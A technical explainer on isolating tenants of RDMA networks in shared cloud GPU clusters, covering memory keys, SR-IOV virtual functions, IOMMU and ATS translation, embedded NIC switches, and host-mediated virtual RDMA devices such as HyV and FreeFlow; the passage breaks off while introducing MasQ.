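# Tenant isolation for RDMA networks in shared cloud GPU clusters

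## RDMA, the shared network and the hostile neighbour

Remote direct memory access (RDMA) lets a computer's network card read or write another machine's memory without involving that machine's processor. It comes from supercomputing, and cloud providers now use it to connect the graphics processor (GPU) servers they rent out for training AI models. One such cluster often serves several customers at once. Their packets cross the same switches, and in some services their programs run on one server and share its network card. Tenant isolation refers to the mechanisms that stop one customer, or tenant, from reading another's data, impersonating it, slowing it down or spying on it.

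RDMA makes tenants hard to isolate because it gets its speed by taking software out of the traffic's path. In most cloud networking, traffic passes through software at some point, and providers put their access rules and logs there.

### How an RDMA write happens

When a program sends data over TCP/IP, the operating system copies the data into its own buffer before transmission, and the receiver's operating system copies it again into the receiving program's memory. With RDMA, according to NVIDIA's *RDMA-aware Networks Programming Guide*, the operating system only establishes a channel, and the two programs then exchange messages without involving the operating system.

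Before a program on machine A can write into the memory of machine B, a program on B must register a buffer. During registration, according to NVIDIA's *Key Concepts*, the operating system checks the permissions on the memory, pins its pages so that they stay in place, and writes into the network card a table that translates the program's addresses into physical ones. The program also sets what others may do with the region, such as remote reads or writes. Registration produces two numbers, a local key that B's own card uses and a memory key (R_Key in InfiniBand documents) that a remote machine must present to read or write the region. A program can register the same buffer several times with different permissions, and each registration has its own keys.

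Each program also needs a queue pair, which is a send queue and a receive queue that together form one end of an RDMA connection, much as a socket does in ordinary networking. Every queue pair belongs to a protection domain, a grouping that determines which queue pairs may use which memory regions. Creating queue pairs and registering memory make up the control path, and on a normal server these commands pass through the operating system's kernel. The transfers themselves make up the data path, which bypasses the kernel. A program places a request on its send queue and writes to a register on the card, and the card then carries out the transfer.

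A still has to learn the address of B's buffer, its memory key and the number of B's queue pair. *Deploying RDMA for Distributed Inference and Training at Scale* (Huang, Cui et al., 2026) describes how ByteDance's production software does this for large messages. The sender asks the receiver for a destination. The receiver allocates a buffer from memory it has already registered and replies with the address and key, which takes one network round trip. The sender then writes the payload in fragments to consecutive addresses. The last fragment includes a small value that triggers a notification to the receiving program, because a plain RDMA write doesn't notify the remote host.

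*Bedrock*, by Xing, Hsu and colleagues, describes the contents of such a packet when it travels over Ethernet. The Ethernet, IP and UDP headers are followed by the number of the target queue pair, a 24-bit sequence number, the memory address, the memory key, the length of the transfer and the data, all in plaintext. When the packet arrives, B's card checks that the queue pair exists, that the memory key is correct for a valid region, and that the address falls inside that region. If any check fails, the card drops the request without notifying the application. Otherwise, it writes the data into memory over PCIe, the server's internal bus.

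No software on B examines the request, so anyone who holds a valid memory key and the matching address can read or write the memory without higher-level authentication. Zhu, Dhakal and colleagues (2025) make this point in *An RDMA-First Object Storage System with SmartNIC Offload*, and consider this kind of access suitable for a trusted supercomputer but risky in a public cloud.

The destination can also be GPU memory. This variant, GPUDirect RDMA, depends on a driver module. According to NVIDIA's *Chapter 43. GPUDirect RDMA Peer Memory Client*, the module gives the network card direct read and write access to GPU memory over both kinds of RDMA network. Zhu and colleagues outline how this would work in a storage system, though they had not yet built it. In their design, the application registers a GPU buffer and obtains its keys through the module. A control channel then carries the buffer's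 address, size and key to the storage server, which writes directly into GPU memory. Anything a training program registers in GPU memory, such as gradients, is protected by the same kind of key as any other buffer.

### Why training needs it, and which network is at stake

A large model does not fit on one GPU, and training it in reasonable time takes thousands, so the GPUs exchange partial results continually. *The Life of a Token* (Avesani, Gu and colleagues, 2026) works through a deliberately small model with each layer split across eight GPUs. In the forward pass, these GPUs must combine a 50-megabyte block of numbers every 1.5 milliseconds. When several copies of the model train on different data, the copies must also combine 256 megabytes of gradients at each update. The work is synchronised, so a few slow machines delay the whole job. At hundreds of gigabits per second, the copying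 and processor time required by TCP/IP become a bottleneck, so clusters use RDMA between servers instead.

Some of this traffic is too heavy even for RDMA. Xu, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Scale-Up Networking*, estimate that when eight GPUs share each layer of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, each GPU needs 235 to 470 gigabytes per second of bandwidth to finish one exchange in one to two milliseconds. A current high-end network card provides 100 gigabytes per second (800 gigabits), and several GPUs may share it. Designers therefore keep the most frequent exchanges on a faster interconnect between neighbouring GPUs and send the rest through network cards.

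A GPU cluster thus has three networks. Oracle, describing its own rented clusters, separates them as follows:

- The front-end network reaches storage, other cloud services and the internet. Datasets, checkpoints and logs travel over it.
- The back-end network joins the servers to each other and carries the RDMA traffic of the training job.
- The accelerator interconnect, such as NVIDIA's NVLink, joins GPUs within a server or across a few servers, often in one rack, and lets one GPU address another's memory directly.

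The accelerator interconnect and the back-end network each need their own isolation. A provider can give every tenant its own GPUs and use the IOMMU, the hardware that limits which memory a device may reach, to confine each GPU to its tenant's memory. Red Hat points out that GPUs belonging to different tenants may still be able to communicate over a shared interconnect until the provider partitions that as well. The same reasoning applies to the back-end network, where RDMA isolation has to work, because limiting what a network card can reach inside its own server does not limit where it can send packets.

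### InfiniBand and RoCE

InfiniBand is a network built for RDMA, with its own cards, switches, addresses and packet format. Oracle puts the delay through one switch at about 500 nanoseconds. A central program, the subnet manager, discovers the layout of the network, assigns an address to every port and fills in the switches' routing tables. It identifies each card, port and switch by a 64-bit number, the GUID. InfiniBand has a weakness, according to Oracle, because its designers planned for many users inside one trusted organisation and not for hostile ones. The subnet manager runs on the same network it manages and must exchange messages with every card, including those in customers' servers. Providers keep tenants apart by dividing the ports into partitions, groups whose members may exchange packets with one another.

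RDMA over Converged Ethernet (RoCE) puts the same operations into Ethernet packets. Its first version works only within a single Ethernet segment. The second, which large clouds use, wraps each RDMA packet in UDP and IP so that ordinary routers can forward it. Programs use the same interface as on InfiniBand. Ethernet switches drop packets when their buffers fill, so operators such as ByteDance turn on a mechanism that pauses traffic on a link before that happens. Oracle built its first large GPU clusters on RoCE partly because engineers already had long experience running and securing Ethernet. The technology is still developing. OpenAI's *Supercomputer networking to accelerate large scale AI training* (2026) announced Multipath Reliable Connection, a protocol that the company designed with AMD, Broadcom, Intel, Microsoft and NVIDIA. NVIDIA describes it as an RDMA transport that spreads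 a single connection over many network paths.

### What a hostile tenant controls

The attacker here is a paying customer who can run any code they like. The provider, its switches and its management systems are trusted, as Xing and colleagues also assume. *ReDMArk* (Rothenberger, Taranov and colleagues, 2021) also considers attackers inside the network, which is a different problem because a tenant would first have to break into the provider's equipment. How much a hostile tenant can do depends on what they have rented.

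In bare-metal tenancy, the customer has root (full administrative control) on a whole physical server, including its network cards. A hostile customer can choose the operating system and driver, and can fabricate RDMA packets with false headers without setting up a queue pair. Oracle found that on InfiniBand they can also change the card's GUID. They can also try to send the packets that configure the network. The provider still controls the switches and the subnet manager, and keeps any restrictions it locked into the card before handing over the server. For example, Oracle's cards accept only firmware with a valid signature.

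A whole-node VM is a virtual machine that takes up an entire server. The customer has root inside the virtual machine, the provider's hypervisor runs underneath, and the IOMMU keeps the network card's memory accesses within the customer's share. For RDMA, this may not put the provider in a much stronger position than bare metal does, because providers usually pass the card, or a virtual function of it, straight through to the guest for speed. *MTRDMA* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) excludes such machines from its protection scheme because the guest's set-up commands never pass through host software, so the host cannot intercept them. An attacker in such a VM then differs from a bare-metal one mainly in lacking whatever card functions the host has kept for itself.

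Shared-NIC tenancy puts several customers' virtual machines or containers on one physical card. The attacker has fewer privileges here but is much closer to the victim. In Wang and colleagues' model, a tenant has root only inside a container and can make any system call, while the operator keeps control of the host's kernel. Xing and colleagues describe two tenants on one machine who share an IP address and use the same remote server. One tenant, without root, can send requests to the other's queue pair on that server and, with the right memory key, reach the other's data. *NeVerMore* (2022) reports a broader flaw that let an unprivileged user bypass the kernel's protections and inject packets into any RDMA connection created on the local card.

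So a bare-metal tenant has more power to attack but is further away, and a defence against one kind of neighbour may do little against the other.

### Six properties

A cluster can be isolated in one sense but not in others. Six properties cover the ways a neighbour can do harm.

- Reachability: no packet from one tenant arrives at another tenant's machines.
- Identity: no tenant can pass as another. Networks decide who belongs to which group by means of identifiers, so a tenant who can forge an identifier may be able to join someone else's group. NVIDIA, in its security guidelines for InfiniBand, describes GUIDs as held in hardware in a way that helps to restrict spoofing, but the same guidelines warn that an untrusted card can report a false one.
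- Fabric control: no tenant can reconfigure the network, for instance by posing as the subnet manager.
- Performance: one tenant's load does not slow another's work. Spare bandwidth does not guarantee this. Wang and colleagues ran a victim at 91.5 gigabits per second on a 100-gigabit card and had a neighbour on the same card open 100 queue pairs that sent tiny messages. The victim fell to 3.3 gigabits per second while the link as a whole carried only about 38, because the neighbour's connections had pushed the victim's out of the card's small internal memory. *Noisy Neighbor* (2025) describes the same kind of attack between containers.
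- Secrecy against observation of shared hardware: no tenant can learn what another is doing by watching how a shared card or switch behaves. Encryption does not secure this property by itself, since timing and load can give activity away even when the contents are unreadable.
- Clean handover: when a server passes from one customer to the next, the previous customer keeps no access to it and leaves no changes behind. On Oracle's InfiniBand clusters the provider removes a server's GUIDs from the customer's partition when the rental ends, which cuts that server off from the rest of the customer's cluster. Anything that a tenant with root altered on the card itself is a separate matter.

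Wang and colleagues built a scheme that limits how many queue pairs and memory regions each container may create. In their tests, it cut the slowdown from 94.5% to 0.08%. They nevertheless call it resource containment and not a security boundary, and they exclude attacks by observation from its scope.

### Why separation starts before the memory key

Memory keys are not enough by themselves to keep memory secret, because the target's card checks them only after a packet has crossed the network. NVIDIA's guidelines state that this check is built into the card's silicon and that an attacker with root on the host cannot turn it off. The card also drops a packet whose key does not belong with its queue pair.

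The key offers weak protection against a stranger because it is a number sent in plaintext, with no cryptography behind it. Xing and colleagues report that several cards issue keys and queue pair numbers in predictable sequences, and Rothenberger and colleagues have demonstrated attacks that guess keys and forge packets. Applications seldom make up for this weakness. None of the 13 publicly available RDMA systems that Xing and colleagues examined used memory windows, which let a program grant narrower, revocable rights within a region.

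Stronger keys would stop only some attacks. Researchers have added cryptography to RDMA packets to deal with forged memory requests, but some attacks don't require access to the victim's data. A malformed packet can push a queue pair into an error state and break the connection. A flood of requests can exhaust the card. Xing and colleagues cite a result in which one or two attacking machines cut normal clients' read throughput by a factor of eight to ten. The only complete defence against such packets is to block them before they reach the card.

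A provider of training clusters can block all traffic between tenants on the back-end network, because both ends of a training job's connections belong to the same customer. It doesn't have to judge whether any particular packet is hostile. The operator of a shared storage service can't do this, because clients of several tenants must be able to reach its servers. Much of the published work on RDMA attacks concerns servers of this kind, which have to rely on the key to separate permitted requests from forbidden ones. Blocking traffic between tenants works best when each server has one tenant. When two tenants share a card, their packets leave by the same cable and may have the same source address, so a switch that filters by port or address cannot tell them apart, and the card or the host has to separate them first.

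## How a network card is divided: SR-IOV virtual functions

Providers usually separate tenants who share a server by making one network card look like several. Single Root I/O Virtualization (SR-IOV), an extension of the PCIe bus, does this in hardware. The provider keeps the real device, the physical function (PF), and gives each tenant a virtual function (VF), a cut-down copy that the tenant operates with an ordinary driver. VMware's *InfiniBand SR-IOV Setup and Performance Study on vSphere 7.x* (2022) describes each VF as having a restricted set of configuration resources, while the PF owns the resources that all the VFs share and manages global functions such as moving data in and out of the card.

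### From the physical function to the virtual machine

SR-IOV is off by default. On an NVIDIA card, the administrator enables it in the firmware, sets a maximum number of VFs and reboots the server. The administrator then writes the number of VFs wanted to a file that the PF's driver provides, and each VF appears on the bus as a new device. NVIDIA's *SR-IOV* manual gives a limit of 127 VFs per port.

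Each VF has its own PCIe identity and register space, according to the Linux kernel documentation's *PCI Express I/O Virtualization Howto* (2009). The identity is a bus, device and function number that distinguishes the VF from every other device in the server. On a two-port card at address 05:00, for instance, the two PFs are 05:00.0 and 05:00.1, and the VFs are numbered from 05:00.2 upwards. Software operates the VF through its register space, which is a range of addresses. An RDMA program starts a transfer by writing to a register, so a tenant with private registers can start transfers without touching anyone else's queues.

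At first the host's own driver claims the new VFs, as it would claim any card. To hand one to a virtual machine, the host takes three steps:

1. It detaches the VF from the network driver and attaches it to VFIO, the Linux framework for giving a program or a virtual machine direct use of a device.
2. The hypervisor maps the VF's registers into the guest's address space. The guest sees a PCIe network card and loads the normal driver for it.
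3. The hypervisor enters the guest's memory into the IOMMU's tables for that VF.

Once a virtual function (VF) is assigned to a virtual machine, neither the guest's set-up commands nor its transfers pass through host software. Intel (2023) notes in a guide to its E810 Ethernet card that the host's administrator then has only limited control over the VF's hardware configuration.

The third step keeps the tenant out of other tenants' memory. A card reads and writes the server's memory by direct memory access (DMA). The Linux kernel documentation's *VFIO* describes DMA as by far the most critical part of handing over a device, because a device that can reach all of memory endangers the whole system. Every DMA request carries the PCIe number of the function that sent it. The IOMMU uses that number to select a set of page tables, and it refuses any address that those tables do not contain. A tenant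 can instruct its VF to write to any address, but the write will land only in memory the hypervisor has assigned to that tenant. The IOMMU isolates the virtual machine as a whole, so programs inside the guest still depend on the guest's operating system and on memory keys for protection from one another.

The boundary holds only for requests that reach the IOMMU. Some cards have internal paths between their functions, and some PCIe bridges forward requests directly between devices below them. Linux therefore sorts devices into IOMMU groups, the smallest sets that it can isolate from the rest of the machine, and allows one owner per group. If two VFs are in the same group, the host cannot safely give them to different tenants. VFIO also has a mode that works without an IOMMU, and therefore without this isolation, but an administrator has to enable it.

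A container that shares the host's kernel can receive a VF through its network namespace, the set of network devices that the kernel makes visible to it. *Noisy Neighbor* assigned each VF to a Docker container this way in its experiments. The host's kernel still runs the driver, so it decides which memory each container may register, and a flaw in that kernel would expose every container.

### The switch inside the card

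All the VFs on a port share one cable, so the card uses an embedded switch to direct packets to the right VF. The switch connects the VFs to the wire and to each other, and the PF's driver controls it. Intel's cards default to a "legacy" mode in which, according to Intel (2025), VF traffic completely bypasses the hypervisor and its software switch. The Linux kernel documentation's *Network Function Representors* describes legacy switching as a simple model based on the MAC address and VLAN number in the Ethernet header. The MAC address identifies a network interface, and the VLAN number divides one Ethernet network into separate segments.

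A cloud needs finer rules than that. Newer cards let the host create a software interface for each VF, called a representor, which stands for the VF's port on the embedded switch. The administrator attaches rules to the representor with ordinary Linux tools, and the card applies them in hardware, so the provider can enforce a policy on packets that no host software handles.

*Alibaba Stellar* (Lu, Gao et al., 2025) describes such an arrangement in Alibaba's AI clusters. A process on the host keeps the full map between the tenants' virtual networks and the physical one. The map is too large for the card, so the process tracks each container's active connections and loads onto the card only the rules those connections need.

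InfiniBand cards instead sort packets by the global identifier (GID) that each packet normally carries, which is a long address containing the GUID of the destination port. The card compares an incoming packet's GID with those of its virtual ports and delivers the packet to the one that matches, according to a workshop presentation by the OpenFabrics Alliance (2016), an industry group for RDMA software. Packets without a GID, or with one that matches no virtual port, go to a default port. If an outgoing packet is addressed to the card's own network address, the card loops it back internally instead of sending it out.

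An Ethernet card's embedded switch can also pass packets directly between two VFs on one port. Packets between two tenants who share a card may therefore never reach the rack's switch, so a rule there is not enough to keep the tenants apart. Either the card has to enforce the rule itself, or the provider has to configure the card to send such traffic out for inspection.

### A network identity for each VF

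On InfiniBand, each VF communicates through a virtual port. The virtual port has its own attributes, including a table of GIDs, a table of P_Keys (the numbers that mark partition membership) and a link state that can differ from the physical port's (OpenFabrics Alliance, 2017). By default, the virtual port shares the physical port's local identifier (LID), the short address that InfiniBand switches use to route packets.

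To the switches, several tenants may therefore appear as one destination. *Towards the InfiniBand SR-IOV vSwitch Architecture* points out that if a virtual machine moves to another server and keeps its LID, every other virtual machine that used that LID loses its connections. The subnet manager can instead assign a separate LID to each virtual port.

A VF gets its identity from both the host and the subnet manager. The host's administrator writes one GUID for the VF and another for its port, using files that belong to the PF. The port's policy is "down" by default, so a new VF cannot communicate until the administrator changes this. If the subnet manager supports virtualisation, it then discovers the virtual port and assigns it to partitions as it would a physical port.

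According to NVIDIA, a tenant's application chooses the P_Key for its connection by position from a table that the subnet manager fills in, so it cannot select a partition that is not in the table. NVIDIA's fabric management software can also record which physical card each virtual GUID belongs to, to protect against forged GUIDs.

The equivalent protections on Ethernet depend more on the administrator. NVIDIA documents several defaults that suit a server with one owner better than a server with rival tenants:

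- A VF receives a random MAC address unless the host assigns one.
- The guest puts VLAN numbers on its own packets. The host can instead fix the VLAN for a VF, in which case the hypervisor's setting determines the tag on outgoing packets and the guest never sees the tags on incoming ones.
- Spoof checking is off. When an administrator turns it on, the card stops a VF from sending packets with any MAC address other than its assigned one. The setting does not survive a restart of the driver.

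The host can also mark a VF as trusted, which lets it enter promiscuous mode and receive traffic that isn't addressed to any other interface, along with all multicast traffic on the port. A hostile tenant should never have that privilege. Cloud management software usually controls these settings. In OpenStack, for example, an agent on each host turns spoof checking on or off for every SR-IOV port.

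Spoof checking covers only the MAC address. The version of RoCE that large clouds use also carries an IP address in every packet, so a provider that distinguishes tenants by IP address needs further rules in the embedded switch or elsewhere.

RoCE uses GIDs too, and their number is limited. The NVIDIA manual describes a GID table that reserves 16 entries for the hypervisor and shares the other 112 among all the VFs. With more than 56 VFs, some get only one entry, which is too few for a VF whose Ethernet interface has an IP address.

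### One GPUDirect transfer, address by address

An example of a single RDMA write helps explain the IOMMU's role. Suppose a tenant's program in a virtual machine has registered a buffer in GPU memory, and a remote machine writes to it. The write involves three kinds of address. The program refers to the buffer by a guest virtual address. The guest's operating system translates this into a guest physical address, which looks like a real hardware address from inside the virtual machine. Only the host physical address corresponds to an actual location in the server.

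Lu and colleagues illustrate the translation with a toy server in which host physical addresses 0x00 to 0x0F belong to the GPU and 0x20 to 0xFF to main memory. The GPU's memory has host physical addresses because each PCIe device exposes a window through which other devices can reach it. Their example follows one buffer in each kind of memory:

| Address | Buffer in GPU memory | Buffer in main memory | Who supplies the translation to this address |
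|---|---|---|---|
| Guest virtual | 0xFB | 0xD4 | The remote machine sends this address in its request |
| Guest physical | 0xE0 | 0xA8 | The guest's driver, in a table on the network card |
| Host physical | 0x00 | 0x20 | The hypervisor, in the IOMMU |

The guest's driver fills in the card's table when the program registers the buffer. It can supply only guest physical addresses, because it has no access to the memory's host physical addresses. The hypervisor has entered the second translation, from guest physical to host physical addresses, in the IOMMU.

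When the remote write to 0xFB arrives, the card looks up the address in its own table and gets 0xE0. It sends 0xE0 to the IOMMU, which returns 0x00. The card caches this translation and writes to 0x00. A PCIe switch between the devices matches 0x00 to the GPU's address window and delivers the data there.

Tenant isolation depends on the guest controlling only the first translation, in the card's table, while the hypervisor controls the second, in the IOMMU. A hostile tenant with root in the guest can put any guest physical address into the card's table, but the IOMMU translates only addresses that the hypervisor has mapped, and those lead to the tenant's own memory or GPU. A bare-metal server has no second translation. In the design Lu and colleagues describe for physical machines, the driver writes host physical addresses directly into the card's table. This does not expose other tenants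 as long as the customer has the whole server.

### What the card can do once it has a translation

The card sends 0xE0 and receives 0x00 using Address Translation Services (ATS), a PCIe feature designed to speed up requests. Without ATS, every request has to travel to the IOMMU in the processor's root complex, at the top of the PCIe tree, even if the GPU and the network card are attached to the same PCIe switch. With ATS, the card requests a translation once, caches it and marks later requests as already translated.

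In Lu and colleagues' experience, the cache holds translations for only tens of thousands of pages. They measured the effect of overflowing it on a 200-gigabit NVIDIA card with 16 connections and deliberately small 4-kilobyte pages. Throughput fell from 190 to 170 gigabits per second for messages above 2 megabytes, and to about 150 above 32 megabytes, as the card fetched translations it no longer held from the IOMMU again.

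Intel's Lu (2023) states in *iommu/vt-d*, a proposed change to the Linux kernel, that the IOMMU checks only whether a device has permission to send requests marked as translated, and does not validate the physical address inside them. AMD's IOMMU likewise checks only that the device's permission bit is set when an address arrives already translated, according to *IOMMU Support for Virtual-Address Remote DMA in an ARMv8 environment* (2025). A card with ATS could therefore write any physical address into a request, mark it as translated and reach memory that no table gave it permission to access. *IOTLB-SC* (2022) lists this among the known ways for a malicious device to bypass an IOMMU.

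A second group of settings, PCIe Access Control Services (ACS), determines the route requests take. With ACS on, switches send traffic between devices up to the root complex, where the IOMMU can inspect it. For bare metal, NVIDIA's *GPU troubleshooting* guide recommends turning ACS off, because the longer route slows transfers between GPU and network card and can hang them. Virtual machines cannot work without ACS, so the guide recommends using ATS to regain full speed.

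A separate NVIDIA guide for virtual machines gives the exact combination of settings. Switches send ordinary requests between devices upwards but let translated requests pass directly from one device to the other. They do not block translated requests, and they check that the sender's PCIe number is plausible for the port it came from. ATS is off by default on NVIDIA's cards, so an administrator has to enable it on each card and reboot the host. The guide covers a single virtual machine that takes over a whole server with eight H200 GPUs, so the only other party on that server is the provider. On a server with several tenants, the same settings would make the protection of the neighbours' memory, as well as the provider's, depend on the card behaving correctly.

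A tenant cannot ordinarily exploit this, because the guest's driver supplies guest physical addresses, and the card's hardware and firmware obtain the translations and apply the mark. An attacker would have to replace the firmware or find a flaw in the card that lets a VF influence those steps. The damage would then depend on the configuration.

With ATS off, the IOMMU still limits each request according to the PCIe number it carries. But the card writes that number, so a compromised card could label one tenant's request with another tenant's VF number. The switch's plausibility check would still pass the request, since both VFs are behind the same port. The card could reach the memory of every virtual machine that has a VF on it, plus any memory the host has opened to the PF. With ATS on, it could reach all physical memory, including that of virtual machines that don't use the card.

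Linux developers have disagreed about which devices should have this power. In 2018, Linux was enabling ATS for any device that supported it. *iommu/vt-d* (2018), a patch for Intel systems, disabled it for devices labeled untrusted, on the grounds that a device could bypass IOMMU security completely by falsely marking its requests as already translated. By 2023, Intel's driver allowed ATS only on certain devices built into the processor chip and listed in the server's firmware. Lu proposed an option to extend it to separate cards, mainly for cloud providers that buy standard servers and install their own adapters.

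Jason Gunthorpe of NVIDIA objected in the same discussion that the driver was confusing hardware capabilities, which firmware tables should describe, with security policy, which the "untrusted" flag should carry. Robin Murphy of Arm thought it unsafe to let users bypass checks that seemed to reflect what Intel had validated. Linux sets the "untrusted" flag for devices attached through external ports such as Thunderbolt, where someone could plug in a hostile device. Linux doesn't set it for a network card in an internal slot, even if several hostile tenants hold VFs on that card.

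AMD offers a stricter arrangement for virtual machines whose memory is encrypted so that the host cannot read it. Normally the IOMMU blocks devices from such a machine's private memory, so data has to pass through shared buffers. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026) explains that with AMD's newer trusted I/O, the IOMMU gives a device access to private memory only after the device has proved its identity and firmware to the guest over a protected link. The processor platform, the card and the guest must all support trusted I/O. The check would expose replaced firmware, but genuine firmware with an exploitable bug would still pass.

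### Alibaba's experience with VFs at scale

Alibaba ran VFs in its AI clusters for years before replacing them, and Lu and colleagues report the problems it had. The company runs customers' programs in secure containers, which offer the same isolation as virtual machines because each has its own Linux kernel on top of a hypervisor. Each container had a VF and at least one GPU. The reported problems were operational failures rather than attacks, but several resulted directly from the way SR-IOV separates tenants.

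Alibaba could not change the number of VFs while customers were using them. Going from two VFs to three, for example, meant removing both existing ones and creating three new ones. NVIDIA's manual likewise allows a change only when no virtual machine holds a VF. Alibaba therefore fixed the number when the server started. It couldn't create many spares because each VF reserved 63 queues and took 2.4 gigabytes of memory, so a hundred would have used 240 gigabytes.

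The two-stage translation made containers slow to start. If the host moves a page of the guest's memory, the translation in the IOMMU becomes wrong, and Alibaba found that the driver inside the container then behaved unpredictably and crashed. The host must therefore pin any page that the card might use. Since the buffers the guest registers aren't visible to the host, it has to pin all of the container's memory in advance. For a container with 1.6 terabytes of memory, this typically took 390 seconds. VMware likewise requires the administrator to reserve a virtual machine's memory before assigning a VF to it.

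The PCIe switches also limited how many VFs could use GPUDirect RDMA. Each of these VFs needs an entry for its PCIe number in a table in the switch, and on one server model that table had room for 32 devices. This model had four network cards, four PCIe switches and eight GPUs. Lu and colleagues put the practical maximum at eight VFs per card, or 32 for the whole server, but Alibaba wanted to run more than 100 containers on some inference servers. The containers beyond the limit could not use GPUDirect RDMA.

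On one server model, Alibaba could not enable ATS while the host's IOMMU was in pass-through mode, in which the host's own devices use physical addresses without translation. It chose ATS and gave up pass-through, which kept GPUDirect fast for the containers but slowed the host's ordinary TCP traffic. The engineers never identified the cause. The IOMMU mode also affects security, because pass-through leaves the PF with access to all of the host's memory, but Alibaba chose the mode here for performance.

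The problem closest to a failure of tenant isolation was in the embedded switch. All containers shared one set of steering rules in the card, and RDMA and TCP packets went through the same sequence of lookups. In one cluster, the TCP rules came first in the table, which slowed RDMA traffic. One container's TCP connections could therefore delay another container's RDMA traffic, even though each container had its own VF.

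In another case, two VFs on different cards in the same server could not communicate over RDMA. Because both VFs belonged to one machine, the driver treated the connection as local and set the MAC addresses to zero, which is correct for traffic that the kernel handles but not for RDMA. The RDMA packets had to leave the server to reach the other card, and the rack's switch discarded them as corrupt.

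Lu and colleagues blame these problems on a design that needs many hardware and software components to work together flawlessly. In its serverless AI platform, Alibaba has replaced VFs for RDMA with virtual devices whose set-up commands pass through the host. This also changes the division of trust described above. The card stores final addresses for GPU memory in its own table and marks requests to the GPU as translated, so they go through the PCIe switch without reaching the IOMMU. The IOMMU still checks requests to main memory, which are not marked as translated.

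### What SR-IOV separates and what stays common

SR-IOV gives each tenant its own:

- Memory access. The IOMMU confines each VF to the memory of the virtual machine that holds it, provided that the card labels its requests honestly and, with ATS on, sends only translations it has received.
- Queues and registers. A tenant creates queue pairs and starts transfers through its own VF and has no access to the registers of another.
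- Network addresses. Each VF has its own GUID and P_Key table on InfiniBand, or its own MAC address on Ethernet. On Ethernet, the host has to turn on spoof checking and fix the VLAN before these identify a hostile tenant reliably.

The tenants on a card continue to share:

- Caches. On NVIDIA's BlueField-3, *Noisy Neighbor* lists the tables for address translation and memory permissions, the cache of connection state and the cache of pending work requests. Outside the card, *IOTLB-SC* adds the IOMMU's own translation cache, which serves every device behind that IOMMU.
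- Processing pipelines. All VFs send and receive through the same hardware, and on this hardware one container slowed another even though each had a separate VF.
- The embedded switch and the port, including the steering rules, the RoCE address table, the cable and, on InfiniBand, usually the LID.
- Firmware. The same code runs the PF and every VF, so a flaw that a tenant can trigger from one VF may affect all the others.

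## Virtual RDMA devices that route set-up commands through the provider

A provider that gives a tenant a virtual function (VF) can no longer refuse the tenant's requests to create a queue pair or register memory. The provider can regain that control by instead giving the tenant a virtual RDMA device whose driver sends set-up commands to software on the host. The host carries out each command on the real card, then gives the tenant direct access to the resulting queue.

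Routing set-up commands through the provider adds little overhead because programs usually set up a connection once and reuse it for many transfers. Most of these designs don't intervene in the transfers, but FreeFlow also handles each request to send data.

### One connection, from command to transfer

Pfefferle, Stuedi and colleagues (2015), in *A Hybrid I/O Virtualization Framework for RDMA-capable Network Interfaces*, describe such a device, HyV, for Linux virtual machines. A connection goes through these steps:

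1. A program in the guest asks for a queue pair. The guest's driver forwards the request to a driver on the host over virtio, a standard channel between a virtual machine and its hypervisor.
2. The host's driver can change or reject the request. If it accepts, the card's ordinary driver creates the queue pair.
3. The host gives the guest's program direct access to the queue and to the card's doorbell, the register a program writes to when it has work for the card.
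4. The program registers a buffer. The host finds the physical pages behind it, pins them and has the card's driver enter their addresses in the card's table.
5. The program connects its queue pair to a remote one, again by a command that passes through the host.
6. The program puts requests in the queue and rings the doorbell. Neither the guest's kernel nor the hypervisor takes part.

The tenant's virtual address is translated into a host physical address in step 4. A VF leaves the last translation to the IOMMU, but HyV can't, because several virtual machines share one PCIe device and the same guest physical address may refer to different memory in each. HyV therefore puts host physical addresses into the card's table, and only the host can write them.

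The host applies its rules during set-up. It can limit how many queue pairs a tenant creates and check the access rights on a buffer when the tenant registers it. After that, the card enforces those rights through memory keys and protection domains.

If the provider later changes a rule, an open connection continues because its transfers bypass the provider's software. To stop it, the host has to withdraw the tenant's access to the queue. In a method that Pfefferle and colleagues outline for saving a virtual machine's state, the host unmaps the RDMA resources or makes them read-only, then waits for the card to finish its outstanding work. This would stop the tenant from posting new requests. To stop a remote machine from using the tenant's registered buffers, the host would also have to cancel the registrations or destroy the queue pair.

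On a 56-gigabit InfiniBand card, HyV's read latency matched bare metal when the program polled for completion. When the program slept until the card notified it, delivering the interrupt through the hypervisor added about 3 microseconds. Registering memory took about twice as long with HyV as on bare metal, and about four times as long with a VF on the same card. When a program registered 1 megabyte, the host pinned 1 megabyte under HyV, whereas assigning the card directly to the guest locked all 16 gigabytes of the virtual machine's memory.

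### A software router for containers

HyV gives the provider no control over individual transfers. *FreeFlow* (Kim, Yu and colleagues, 2019) puts software in both the set-up path and the data path to allow bandwidth limits and metering of the kind clouds already apply to TCP. A router process on each host operates the card, and a modified RDMA library in each container passes the container's commands to the router. Applications need little or no change.

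When a container asks for a queue pair, the router creates the real one. When the container registers a buffer, the router allocates shared memory of the same size and registers that memory with the card. The application's buffer and the shared memory can use the same physical pages, which avoids copying. To set this up, the application can allocate the buffer through a new function, which took a one-line change in TensorFlow, or the library can replace the pages behind an existing buffer. The router maps each buffer only into the container that owns it.

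This arrangement adds an address translation, because a remote program uses the buffer's address in the container and the receiving card needs its address in the receiver's router. FreeFlow keeps a central table that matches the two addresses. The sender's router looks up the entry, caches it and uses the second address in the request. The receiving card then finds the physical page in its own table, as it would for an ordinary program.

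The router can check a rule each time a container asks to send data. The prototype gives each connection an allowance that refills at a fixed rate, and it delays any request that exceeds the allowance. In tests with caps from 1 to 40 gigabits per second, the measured rate stayed close to the cap, and the limiting used 6% extra processor time.

In principle, the router can apply a changed rule to an open connection at the next request, but the prototype reads the rate limit when it creates the queue pair, and Kim and colleagues don't describe updating it afterwards. The router also enforces rules mainly on the sending side, because the receiver's router isn't notified of a remote write. FreeFlow allows connections to machines that don't run its router, and nothing checks the individual writes those machines send.

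For a 2-byte message, the router raised latency from 1.8 to 2.4 microseconds. It keeps latency this low by having one processor core constantly check for requests. A mode that doesn't occupy a core in this way raised latency to 17 microseconds. Throughput matched bare metal for messages of 8 kilobytes or more but was lower for smaller ones, because a single router thread could not keep up.

### Attaching the rule to the queue pair

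*MasQ* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2020), short for "queue masquerade", returned to a direct data path and applied it to virtual private clouds, in which each customer has a private network with its own security rules. All RDMA communication involves at least one queue pair, so a host that controls how each queue pair behaves can enforce isolation and security rules without handling the packets.

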